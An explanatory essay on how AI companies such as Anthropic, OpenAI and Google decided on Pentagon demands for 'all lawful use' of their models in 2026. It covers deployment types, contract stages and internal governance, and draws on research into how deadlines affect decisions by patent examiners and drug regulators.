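# How AI companies should decide on high-stakes government deployments under time pressure

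## What is a high-stakes government deployment, and who in a company decides on it?

In a high-stakes government deployment, a company supplies an AI system to a public body that can use it to kill, detain, surveil or investigate people, or for work with comparably serious consequences. The best-known suppliers are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX). They build large language models, which are general-purpose systems that read and write text and code and can operate other software as "agents". In the best-documented cases, the customer is the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

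### One model, many jobs

Deployments for office work involve the most people. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how the Pentagon gave staff access to OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on GenAI.mil, its in-house AI platform. Within weeks, more than 2 million people used the platform in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026).

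Intelligence analysis means sifting messages, images and documents for something worth acting on. The US military's Africa Command justified buying Microsoft's AI tools by saying it would otherwise have trouble "extracting actionable insights from vast amounts of data", in a passage quoted by The Intercept (2024). Targeting means choosing what or whom to strike. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's model, Claude, in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". Policing covers searching records, identifying suspects and deciding whom to investigate. Cyber operations include defending one's own networks and breaking into other people's.

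Of these, only office work normally falls outside the definition, but it can easily come within it. For example, a summary of personnel files is no longer just clerical work if somebody uses it to choose whom to investigate.

One model can do all five because it has no separate part for each. A model that can summarize a procurement file can also summarize a surveillance file. Deployments differ in how the company trained the model to refuse, what filters it runs, and what the contract forbids. For example, in 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the arrangement to suit the agency's work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).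 National security customers had a different version, Claude Gov, with looser terms. By January 2026 those terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Contracts can be as general as the models they cover. OpenAI (2025) announced its Pentagon award with examples from health care for service members, purchasing data and cyber defence. The Pentagon's own notice of the award, reproduced on the procurement-data site HigherGov, listed "warfighting" first. Both descriptions were accurate, so anyone at OpenAI who approved the deal with health care in mind also approved warfighting uses.

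### The American setting

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI would build prototypes for it. *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (CDAO, 2025) set a ceiling of $200 million on each award and listed warfighting, intelligence and business systems among the uses. OpenAI had announced its award a month earlier.

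The Intercept later sued for the deals' paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The documents show that, besides selling software, the companies agreed to advise on the Pentagon's AI strategy, brief it on how they expected their models to develop, and join its staff in tabletop exercises. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats.

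The second fixture is the Department of War's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), a directive that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. Its seven flagship projects range from GenAI.mil to an "Agent Network" for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. Such a clause, also worded as "all lawful purposes", lets the government use the system for anything the law allows. A company that accepts it cannot keep a red line, meaning a use it has said in advance it will not support, unless the law also forbids that use.

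In the directive, Hegseth also wanted the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release, and he made that a primary criterion for future purchases. The reasoning was that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a model reliably does what its makers and users intend. A supplier may therefore face an urgent request each time it releases a new model.

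On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put AI on classified networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the purpose as "lawful operational use". Outsiders know little about the terms. Two days before the 180 days ran out, Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth that Congress had received no details of the contracts beyond the phrase "for lawful operational use".

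### The life of a deal

The request that starts a deal may go to one of the AI company's partners instead of the company itself. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov through Anthropic's partner platforms in March 2025, months before Anthropic had its own prototype agreement. Microsoft likewise resells OpenAI's technology. A company that sells through partners therefore makes its first decision when it settles what those partners may provide and to whom. A company that refuses at this point loses little beyond the sale, though preparation can already have created some pressure to go ahead. Anthropic's security clearance, for example, took 18 months of vetting, according to the district court.

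The next stage is the prototype agreement. The Pentagon used a form called an "other transaction agreement", which is exempt from most federal purchasing rules and so moves faster. The headline figure of $200 million is misleading because it was a ceiling. GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* noted that the Pentagon committed $1.9 million to OpenAI at the start. With so little money committed and few people yet dependent on the product, a company can still let the agreement lapse with little disruption. It needs to keep track of the end date, which can change. HigherGov records that the end of OpenAI's agreement moved from June 2026 to June 2027.

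The stakes then rise when the parties modify the contract. OpenAI's case is the best documented. On 6 February 2026, the company and the government signed a document indicating agreement on an expanded contract. The Pentagon later released a text of that version which called for models with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI and the Pentagon both say the text was a draft. OpenAI says it rejected the phrase and the Pentagon agreed to remove it, and a Pentagon spokesman said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. A government lawyer first confirmed the text as the executed version and then withdrew the confirmation, so the public still has no confirmed copy. A further amendment, dated 27 February, allowed OpenAI's models onto the military's classified networks and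 provided for company engineers to work inside combatant commands.

Within eight months, an agreement to build prototypes had become a deployment on classified networks through amendment. A company that reviews only new contracts would have reviewed only the mildest version, in the summer of 2025. Just before such an amendment is probably the last point at which a company can refuse without losing much, because it would normally give up only the expansion and keep its existing work.

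A company is bound when it signs, but the customer can announce the deal before then, which makes it hard to walk away. When the Pentagon announced its classified-network agreements in May, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the companies were still finalising the details.

During technical rollout, cloud providers and the Pentagon test the model before approving it for operations. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised those tests for its model, Claude. Once a model is approved, people build habits around it. Swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining users takes far longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. The Pentagon ordered Claude off its systems in early March 2026 and allowed 180 days for the removal. On 10 September, after that deadline, Under Secretary Emil Michael said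 "about 90%" of the classified work had been moved, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

The last stage is a change of use, which can happen at any time after rollout. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude for GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told the company to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to drop two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. By then its models were deeply embedded in military systems, which made a refusal harder on both sides. The dispute ended in an ultimatum and a supply chain risk designation. This designation is a government finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, and it bars the supplier's products from those systems.

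### Three ways to deliver a model

How much a company can do after signature depends on where the model runs.

In a hosted cloud deployment, the model runs on servers that the AI company owns or rents, and officials use it over a network, much as anyone uses a chatbot. The company can operate its full safety stack: refusal training, filters, classifiers (small programs that flag suspect requests) and monitoring. It can usually suspend a customer too.

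In a private cloud, the model runs on machines set aside for one customer, often in a large cloud provider's secure data centre. The AI company's contract and security clearance then determine whether it may read the logs or install an update.

An air-gapped deployment runs on a network with no connection to the company, so the company cannot watch, update or suspend it. Anthropic is effectively in this position with Pentagon systems. Once it hands over the model, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it, a point that the district court found undisputed. Claude Gov includes a tool that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. Its usage policy for the Pentagon is a written promise that it has no technical means of enforcing.

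A cloud can sit inside a classified network, so the word "cloud" alone doesn't show how much control a company keeps over a deployment. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes its classified deployment as cloud-only, with a safety stack that the company runs and updates itself and security-cleared staff "in the loop". It contrasts this with "edge" devices, such as a computer aboard a drone, where nobody from the company could intervene. If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI keeps some ability to notice a breach, though it may not keep it for long. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 tells national security agencies to write contracts ensuring that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they rely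 on. The government understandably doesn't want a supplier to be able to switch off a tool in the middle of an operation, but a company that can do less after delivery has to settle more beforehand.

### Who takes part, and what they are rewarded for

Companies say little in public about how they pay or promote the people who work on these deals, so most of what follows is inference from the jobs themselves.

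Sales staff find customers and bring in contracts, and they earn nothing from a contract that falls through. Some come from the defence industry. Steve Sloss, Anthropic's point person for pitching US intelligence agencies, previously worked at the military software firm Palantir, according to Poulson, who writes an independent newsletter. Lawyers look for wording that will withstand a challenge and liabilities the company can accept. A lawyer can do that job perfectly and still approve a deal that is lawful but unwise. Policy staff manage relations with officials, which a refusal damages. Safety researchers know best where the model fails, but their standing comes from research and from models that ship, and a negotiation over contract terms may be finished before anyone asks them.

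The chief executive is responsible for revenue, reputation, staff morale and the company's standing in Washington. At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, was also the negotiator. He exchanged emails and draft clauses with Michael from December 2025 to March 2026, and brought the head of policy, Sarah Heck, to the decisive meeting with Hegseth. His emails included evidence about the model's weaknesses. OpenAI gives safety researchers with security clearances a role once its system is running, but doesn't mention one for them in the decision to sign.

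The board of directors can overrule a chief executive but rarely sees a contract in draft. It can also face competing interests. Anthropic is a public-benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in court that Google and Amazon Web Services each hold 10% or more of its stock. Both signed their own classified-network agreements that May. OpenAI recruited Paul Nakasone, a former head of US Cyber Command, before winning a $3.5 million contract with that command. Poulson asked OpenAI how it had handled any real or perceived conflict of interest and got no reply.

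The officials negotiating with the company also have incentives. Hegseth's directive requires monthly reports on "deployment velocity" for the flagship projects.

A company can require checks before these people sign a deal. A gate is a point in a deal that nobody can pass until named people have checked specified things and recorded a decision. A review body is a standing group inside the company that examines proposed deals and issues findings. Its findings are advisory if executives can set them aside, and binding if a negative one stops the deal. An override is an executive's decision to go ahead despite a negative finding.

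All of this takes time to build. At the meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Three days is long enough to read a contract, but too short to test a model on a new task, get a security clearance for the researcher who understands its failures, or agree on who has the authority to refuse. What should a company already have in place when a request comes with a deadline?

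## How did AI companies decide on military terms in 2026?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had to answer the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful" use in the first four months of 2026. Anthropic refused on 26 February, OpenAI signed on 27 February, and Google signed on 27 April. xAI also accepted similar terms, but there is too little public information to trace how it decided.

How much time each company had seems to have mattered less than what it had decided beforehand. Anthropic had three days and used two, because it only had to decide whether to give up two existing limits. OpenAI has not described any deadline, but it changed its contract three days after agreeing to it. Google signed ten weeks before the Pentagon's general deadline of 8 July, after two months of warnings from its staff.

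### Anthropic had drawn its limits beforehand

The meeting on Tuesday 24 February came late in the dispute. Amodei and Michael had been exchanging draft clauses since December, so each knew what the other wanted. O'Brien (2026), in *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands*, reported that the Pentagon sent new contract language that week and that Anthropic said it was not walking away from the talks. By Friday morning, Nolan (2026), in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'*, was describing the Pentagon's offer as its "best and final" one.

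Amodei turned down the Pentagon's terms on Thursday, a day before the deadline. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said that mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons had never been part of Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon and that he would not add them.

He gave a different kind of reason for each. On weapons, he made the technical claim that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved. He allowed that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research on reliability. On surveillance, he argued that the law lags behind the technology. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's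 life. Better models could therefore remove the objection to autonomous weapons but not the objection to surveillance, which is one of principle. A stronger privacy law might still make the surveillance term in the contract unnecessary.

Anthropic had to decide whether to keep two exclusions, knowing what the government had threatened to do if it did. This was a much smaller question than whether to work with the military, which Anthropic had settled years earlier. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. In a CBS News interview, he said Anthropic accepted roughly 98 to 99 percent of military uses, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's CEO drew two red lines. The Pentagon said no*. Because so little was in dispute, nobody at Anthropic had to read an unfamiliar contract from start to finish in three days.

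The Pentagon still relied on Claude after Anthropic refused its terms, so Amodei offered to help it move to another supplier and to keep Claude available in the meantime. On 4 March, Anthropic received a letter from the Pentagon confirming its designation as a supply chain risk, according to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

### OpenAI signed on Friday and amended on Monday

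OpenAI already had a prototype agreement before 27 February, dating from the previous summer. On 6 February it had also signed the document about an expanded contract whose text is still in dispute. OpenAI says it had stayed out of classified work until then because it "did not feel that our safeguards and systems were ready".

The last few days were still hectic. Earlier that week, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly supported Anthropic's position on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On Friday, the Trump administration said it was labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced its own deal (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). On Saturday, OpenAI published its reasons and extracts from the contract. That night, Altman took questions on X and said the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look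 good".

On Monday 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language on surveillance to their agreement. In an internal memo that circulated on social media, Altman wrote that the company "shouldn't have rushed" to get the agreement out on Friday. He said the company had been trying to calm things down and prevent something worse, but that the result "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

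OpenAI signed partly because it believed the US military needs strong AI models. It also wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI companies, which Altman feared could end with the government nationalizing a laboratory or forcing one to hand over its technology. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to settle with Anthropic, and it opposed the designation.

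The remaining reason was that OpenAI believed it could keep its safeguards. It listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It planned to enforce them with its own safety stack. Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security partnerships, said that Anthropic's classified deployments, by contrast, had reduced guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies, which "on their own, are not a guarantee of anything". She has a point, since Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing its policy on Pentagon systems.

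Calming the dispute was the only one of these reasons that favoured speed. An agreement reached a month later could have included the same safeguards and the same request on behalf of other companies, but it could hardly have headed off that Friday's confrontation. Altman said OpenAI would "look like geniuses" if the deal led to de-escalation, and that otherwise people would go on calling the company rushed and careless. The deal failed to calm the dispute over Anthropic, as the formal designation followed within five days. It is harder to say whether the deal made relations between the Pentagon and the rest of the industry calmer than they would have been.

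### What exactly did OpenAI rush?

Altman's two admissions differ slightly. On X he said the deal was rushed. In the memo he regretted rushing to get it out on Friday and said such complicated issues "demand clear communication". A better communications plan can address a rushed announcement, but preventing a rushed decision requires someone with the power to delay signing.

There is decent evidence that OpenAI had prepared much of the decision. It had been discussing an expanded contract for at least three weeks. It had previously judged itself unready for classified work, which suggests that someone was considering whether it was ready. The main elements of its cloud-only design were the same on Monday as on Friday.

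The contract's surveillance terms, by contrast, changed on Monday. The new text prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data the government buys. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. Because the changes affected who may use the product, the problem was more than a badly worded announcement.

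Mulligan's answers over the weekend also suggest that OpenAI signed before it had finished deciding what it needed, at least on surveillance. Asked about purchased data, she said "We can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets", though she added that the contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance. By Monday OpenAI had a clause covering the purchase and use of such data to track Americans. The problem was already known when OpenAI signed on Friday, since Amodei had used it as his main example the day before.

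The Atlantic reported that Anthropic had sought similar guarantees and that they were a major obstacle in its talks. A more favourable reading of OpenAI's decision, then, is that the Pentagon would have refused it this language on Friday too, and gave way only after the public reaction. If so, OpenAI got by amendment what no company could have got beforehand. But it was bargaining after it had already agreed, when the Pentagon was free to say no, and a company can't count on public criticism to win it better terms.

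Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, called the new surveillance language a significant improvement but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons.

Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned because she thought the company had not sufficiently defined its guardrails before announcing its Pentagon deal. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got", as quoted in Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). She stressed that her complaint was about process and spoke warmly of Altman and the team. OpenAI defended the terms, saying the agreement created "a workable path" and made its red lines clear, but this does not show how long anyone deliberated.

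Kalinowski worked on robots and hardware, and she isn't publicly known to have taken part in the negotiations. Her resignation is therefore good evidence that a senior technical employee thought there was too little deliberation, but weaker evidence that little took place. Some other employees and outside analysts asked for independent lawyers to read the full contract and share their analysis with concerned staff. OpenAI says government rules prevent it from publishing the whole contract because it covers a classified system.

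### Google had two months of warning

Most of what outsiders know about Google's decision comes from people who opposed it. Google's own account is short and begins well before the deal.

In 2018 more than 4,600 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to identify objects in drone footage, and at least 13 resigned, according to TechSpot. Google chose not to renew the contract. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 it removed those prohibitions.

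Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, defended the change. "The benefits have to substantially outweigh the risks of harm," he said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He repeated the test that April in a TIME interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), and added that the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could assume democratic values would win. Both interviews took place at least a year before the Pentagon deal, so they show what rule Google meant to use but not how it applied the rule in 2026.

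Google was still using that rule in January 2026. At a staff meeting, Tom Lue, DeepMind's vice-president of global affairs, said the company had a "robust process" for judging defence partnerships and that the central question was "whether the benefits substantially exceed the risks". Hassabis said he was "very comfortable" with the approach and that Google should work with democratically elected governments. Business Insider reported these remarks from a recording, according to Claw Times.

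The most detailed inside account of the following months is *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, campaigned against Google's deal on classified use and left the company on 9 June. He is one participant with a strong view, and he could not see executives' private discussions. He writes that on 26 February he read that Google was close to a deal. He posted a call to stand with Anthropic in an internal channel, and more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart.

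Turner then organised a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, asking him to stop any deal that crossed basic red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons. He says about 250 people signed in a day or two. Around 9 March, Dean and other Google researchers signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Later that month the New York Times, as quoted by Turner, reported that the brief had added to some officials' worry that Google might sign a deal and then back out, as it had in 2018. So the protests may have slowed the deal, but by making Google look unreliable to its customer rather than by making anyone inside Google review the terms.

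Turner writes that senior managers told him throughout March that Google would not accept "all lawful use". Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* cites another DeepMind researcher, unnamed, who described the same assurances. Turner did not believe the assurances and used his holiday to draft a 25-page proposal for contract limits and a review body.

Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis replied that two senior policy staff should evaluate it. Turner forwarded it to them and heard nothing. After he reminded them, one of them referred him to more junior staff. When he spoke to the junior staff about a week later, they seemed keen but told him he would wait months for an answer. He went back to the senior staff, pointed out the July deadline, and asked them to decide whether Hassabis should look at the proposal again. They did not answer,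 and Google signed on 27 April.

If Turner's account is right, nobody was responsible for the proposal or had a deadline to decide on it, and nobody rejected it. Turner allows that there may have been "some unknown but legitimate complication". Policy staff in the middle of a confidential negotiation, for example, might have been unable to discuss the proposal with a researcher, even one referred by someone senior. Turner also concedes that the Pentagon would have refused his terms, though he thinks Google could then have walked away. Google's public statements about the deal do not mention the proposal, so nobody can compare his version with the company's.

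Google employees had some public notice that a decision was coming. Press reports on 16 April, collected in OECD's *Google Negotiates Pentagon Deal for Gemini AI with Safeguards* (2026), described talks with the Pentagon about classified use of Gemini, Google's main AI model. More than 600 employees then wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asking him to reject all classified work because Google's representatives could not know how the military was using the technology. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that they sent the letter on the day Google signed the deal.

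Google did not tell its employees that it had signed the deal, and they learned of it from news stories in group chats. An internal newsletter that Monday carried a note from Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, that supported "the consensus that has emerged in the field regarding lawful use of AI" but did not mention a contract. On Tuesday he defended the deal in a memo, which the Financial Times reported. He wrote that continued work with governments would help democracies "benefit from responsible technologies", according to TechYes' *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*.

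Unlike OpenAI, Google has announced no change to its terms since, but it has faced opposition from its staff. Employees in Britain launched a bid to unionize within about a week, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). A director resigned in June, as *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported, and by August several employees had publicly said that they left over the deal, according to *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (Axios, 2026). Dean also left in August, to found a company, and has not publicly linked his departure to the Pentagon. The research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October, six months after the signing. She said in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) that she could no longer work for a company that would help kill people.

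### Did the refusal come from a better process?

Anthropic was better prepared, but only on two specific points, where it could answer quickly. A company that has written down "no mass domestic surveillance" can compare a draft clause with it in an afternoon. Google can't apply its test until someone has estimated the benefits and harms, which requires knowing roughly what the customer will do. Turner argues that an "any lawful" clause makes this impossible, because Google agrees to the uses before it can learn what they are. The 600 employees made much the same point about classified work in general.

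Hassabis told his biographer that it isn't realistic to fix bright lines years ahead, because "you'll probably draw the lines in the wrong places", though he was talking about DeepMind's governance and not the Pentagon. Anthropic's surveillance limit is a fair example of the risk, since it protects Americans and relies on the law to protect everyone else. Turner used the same restriction in his petition and later regretted asking for too little.

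Companies also have to interpret their own bright lines. While Amodei was arguing with the Pentagon about autonomous weapons, Anthropic entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to build technology for voice-controlled, autonomous drone swarms, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). The pitch may have been consistent with Anthropic's limits, since a person giving spoken orders could still choose the targets, but outsiders can't check without seeing the proposal.

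Google entered the same contest, advanced, and withdrew on 11 February. *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (Bloomberg, 2026) cites records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review, although Google officially blamed a lack of "resourcing". Google later accepted the "all lawful" clause, but it had apparently left this contest on ethical grounds. The company that later refused the clause had also bid in the contest. Anyone who ranks the two companies' procedures by their answers to the clause has to explain their decisions about the contest too.

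There were also serious arguments for signing. Altman said he was surprised that so many critics trusted unelected technology executives over officials who answer to Congress and ultimately to voters. He said he was "terrified" of AI companies acting as if they were more powerful than the government, but that a government in favour of mass domestic surveillance would terrify him too. Amodei agrees that military decisions belong to the government. The two men differ on whether a supplier may refuse to allow a lawful use that it thinks is dangerous or wrong, and a careful review could reach either conclusion.

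A supplier that signs may also keep some influence. OpenAI secured a role for its own engineers and researchers in the deployment, and within three days it got better terms on surveillance. Google's contract is less encouraging. It says the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives the company no right to veto lawful operations. Because no outsider knows what the Pentagon first asked for, this does not prove Turner's claim that taking part achieved nothing. Still, OpenAI had asked for its terms to be open to every company, and Google ended up with language that Bullock considers unenforceable. Either the Pentagon did not offer Google the same terms or Google did not insist on them.

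### What nobody outside the companies knows

The public knows who negotiated for Anthropic and which limits he defended, but not whether the board voted, whether anyone inside the company argued for accepting the terms, or who approved the drone proposal. Amodei brought technical findings into the negotiation through his emails. Anthropic's refusal doesn't show whether a researcher could have stopped a deal that Amodei wanted.

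The public account of OpenAI's decision has gaps for the three weeks between 6 and 27 February. Mulligan explained what the company demanded, and she and Boaz Barak, who works on alignment and safety there, defended the result, but neither described the approval itself. OpenAI has not said who decided that its safeguards, earlier judged unready, were now ready, what test they used, whether its directors saw the contract, or who noticed that the surveillance language needed more work. The remedy would depend on whether executives overrode staff who had raised the issue of purchased data before Friday, or nobody had raised it and the review missed something that was in the news.

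Of the three companies, only Google is known to have held a review that apparently stopped a military project, but the least is known about its review of this deal. Google told the BBC in October that it follows a consistent process for reviewing and signing public-sector contracts, in line with its acceptable use policy and AI principles, and that staff can raise concerns safely, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I am ashamed of my work"), a Chinese summary of the BBC's report (王, 2026). Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from DeepMind that month, told the BBC that Google's governance was too weak for classified military work. Google has not said whether the people who reviewed the drone contest also reviewed the April deal or, if so, what they concluded.

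Google's reviewers may never have had the chance to consider the April deal. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that it was an amendment extending an existing Pentagon contract to classified networks. The drone contest, by contrast, was a new project with an obvious military purpose. A review process that looks for new projects could catch the contest and miss the amendment, even though the amendment allowed far more uses.

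## What do deadlines do to the quality of decisions?

Three Pentagon deals are too few to show whether a deadline made any of them worse, and nobody can know what OpenAI or Google would have signed with another month. Better evidence comes from offices that make the same kind of decision hundreds or thousands of times, because researchers can compare the hurried decisions with the rest. The best evidence of this kind comes from studies of patent examiners, drug regulators and government buyers.

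A deadline can harm decisions in three ways. It may leave people less time to think. It may act as a cutoff, prompting a rush of approvals that would otherwise have come later or not at all. Or the other party to a negotiation may have chosen it to get better terms. Studies of deadlines are easy to misread if these effects are confused. Extra reviewers would help with a shortage of thinking time but would do little for a company whose staff are paid for closing deals by the end of the quarter.

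### Less time for each decision

The cleanest evidence on thinking time comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, which sets the number of hours an examiner should spend on an application and cuts it by 10 to 15 percent at each promotion. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours in a junior pay grade and 23.4 in a senior one. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), Frakes and Wasserman followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. They compared each examiner with the same examiner before promotion, so differences in leniency between examiners can't explain the result. Supervisors also assign applications more or less at random, so senior examiners probably don't get easier ones.

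As the hours patent examiners had to review each application fell by about half, the share of applications they granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points. The lower figure accounts for examiners' years of experience. The overall grant rate was 68 percent. Examiners with less time did less of their own searching and made fewer rejections for obviousness. Those rejections take the most work because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents to show that the invention was an obvious step.

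To see whether the extra patents were bad, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application. Both foreign offices accepted about 44 percent of these inventions. The foreign acceptance rate was 7 points lower for patents granted by the most senior US examiners than for patents the same examiners would have granted as juniors. Foreign acceptance is a rough measure of quality, but the drop is consistent with the extra patents being worse.

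The examiners' mistakes leaned towards granting applications because of a legal default. An application counts as valid unless the examiner can give reasons against it, so an examiner who runs out of time has to grant it. This is probably the most useful finding here for an AI company, which also has a default, even if nobody has written it down. If Turner's account is right, the unfinished review of his proposal at Google did not delay the deal. If nobody could sign until a reviewer had recorded a finding, the same shortage of time would instead cause delays and lost contracts.

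The main weakness of the patent study is that promotion also brings less supervision, and the most senior examiners sign off their own work. Frakes and Wasserman reply that grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, where formal supervision stays the same, and that an examiner who was just slacking would have no special reason to drop obviousness rejections. They concede that supervisors may informally relax their oversight at those earlier promotions. A company should worry whether the cause is less time or less supervision, since its chief executive has very few hours for any one contract and almost nobody checking the result.

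The size of the effect among patent examiners doesn't carry over to AI companies. An examiner works alone, for an average of 19 hours per application, while a company can put ten people on a contract for three days. But extra people only help with work that can be divided, such as reading the schedules of a long contract.

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1988) had people choose between gambles on a computer that recorded which information they looked at. Under time pressure, people worked faster, and then concentrated on the information that mattered most. This was often sensible, since in the study's simulations several crude rules of thumb did better under a time limit than a thorough method that got cut off halfway. Similarly, a team reviewing a draft contract would do better to go straight to the clauses on permitted use, monitoring and suspension than to start on page one and read until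 the deadline.

Groups also tend to discuss what every member already knows and to settle on what most of them wanted at the start. Kelly and Karau (1999) had small groups choose between products, and varied the time available and the members' initial preferences. Time pressure could make the group's choice better or worse, depending on those preferences. So a hurried group's decision mostly reflects the opinions its members brought to the meeting. If the only person who knows that the model fails at some task is junior or absent, the group may never hear about it.

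These experiments mostly use students, last minutes rather than days, and carry no real consequences for bad decisions. They are decent evidence about what people skip under time pressure, but a company can't use them to estimate how many bad contracts to expect.

### A cutoff pulls approvals forward

In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, collect fees from drug companies. In return, the FDA agreed to review important new drugs within six months and most others within twelve months, later ten. It had to meet these deadlines for 90% of drugs or risk losing tens of millions of dollars for staff.

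*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) reported that drugs approved shortly before FDA review deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs. The FDA objected that the data contained errors. Carpenter admitted leaving out "four or five" black-box warnings, the most serious kind on a US drug label, but said the FDA's own records had missed many too. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the original study found severe problems with 14 percent of near-deadline drugs and 3 percent of the rest. After correction, the figures were 15 percent of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5 percent of 226 others.

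After the correction, the estimated risk was still three times as high, down from almost five times. Those percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a handful of drugs changes the result considerably.

The follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011), covered more drugs and gave a better account of the timing. It first looked at when the FDA had approved 1,034 drugs since 1950. For important drugs under the six-month deadline, the approval rate in month six was eight times the rate in month four, and it then dropped nearly twelvefold by month eight. There was no such spike before the deadlines existed, and when the deadline for ordinary drugs moved from twelve months to ten, the spike moved too. This is very strong evidence that deadlines change when regulators approve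 drugs.

They then compared the safety records of 337 drugs. Those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) Withdrawals are rare, so the 6.92 figure is a rough estimate.

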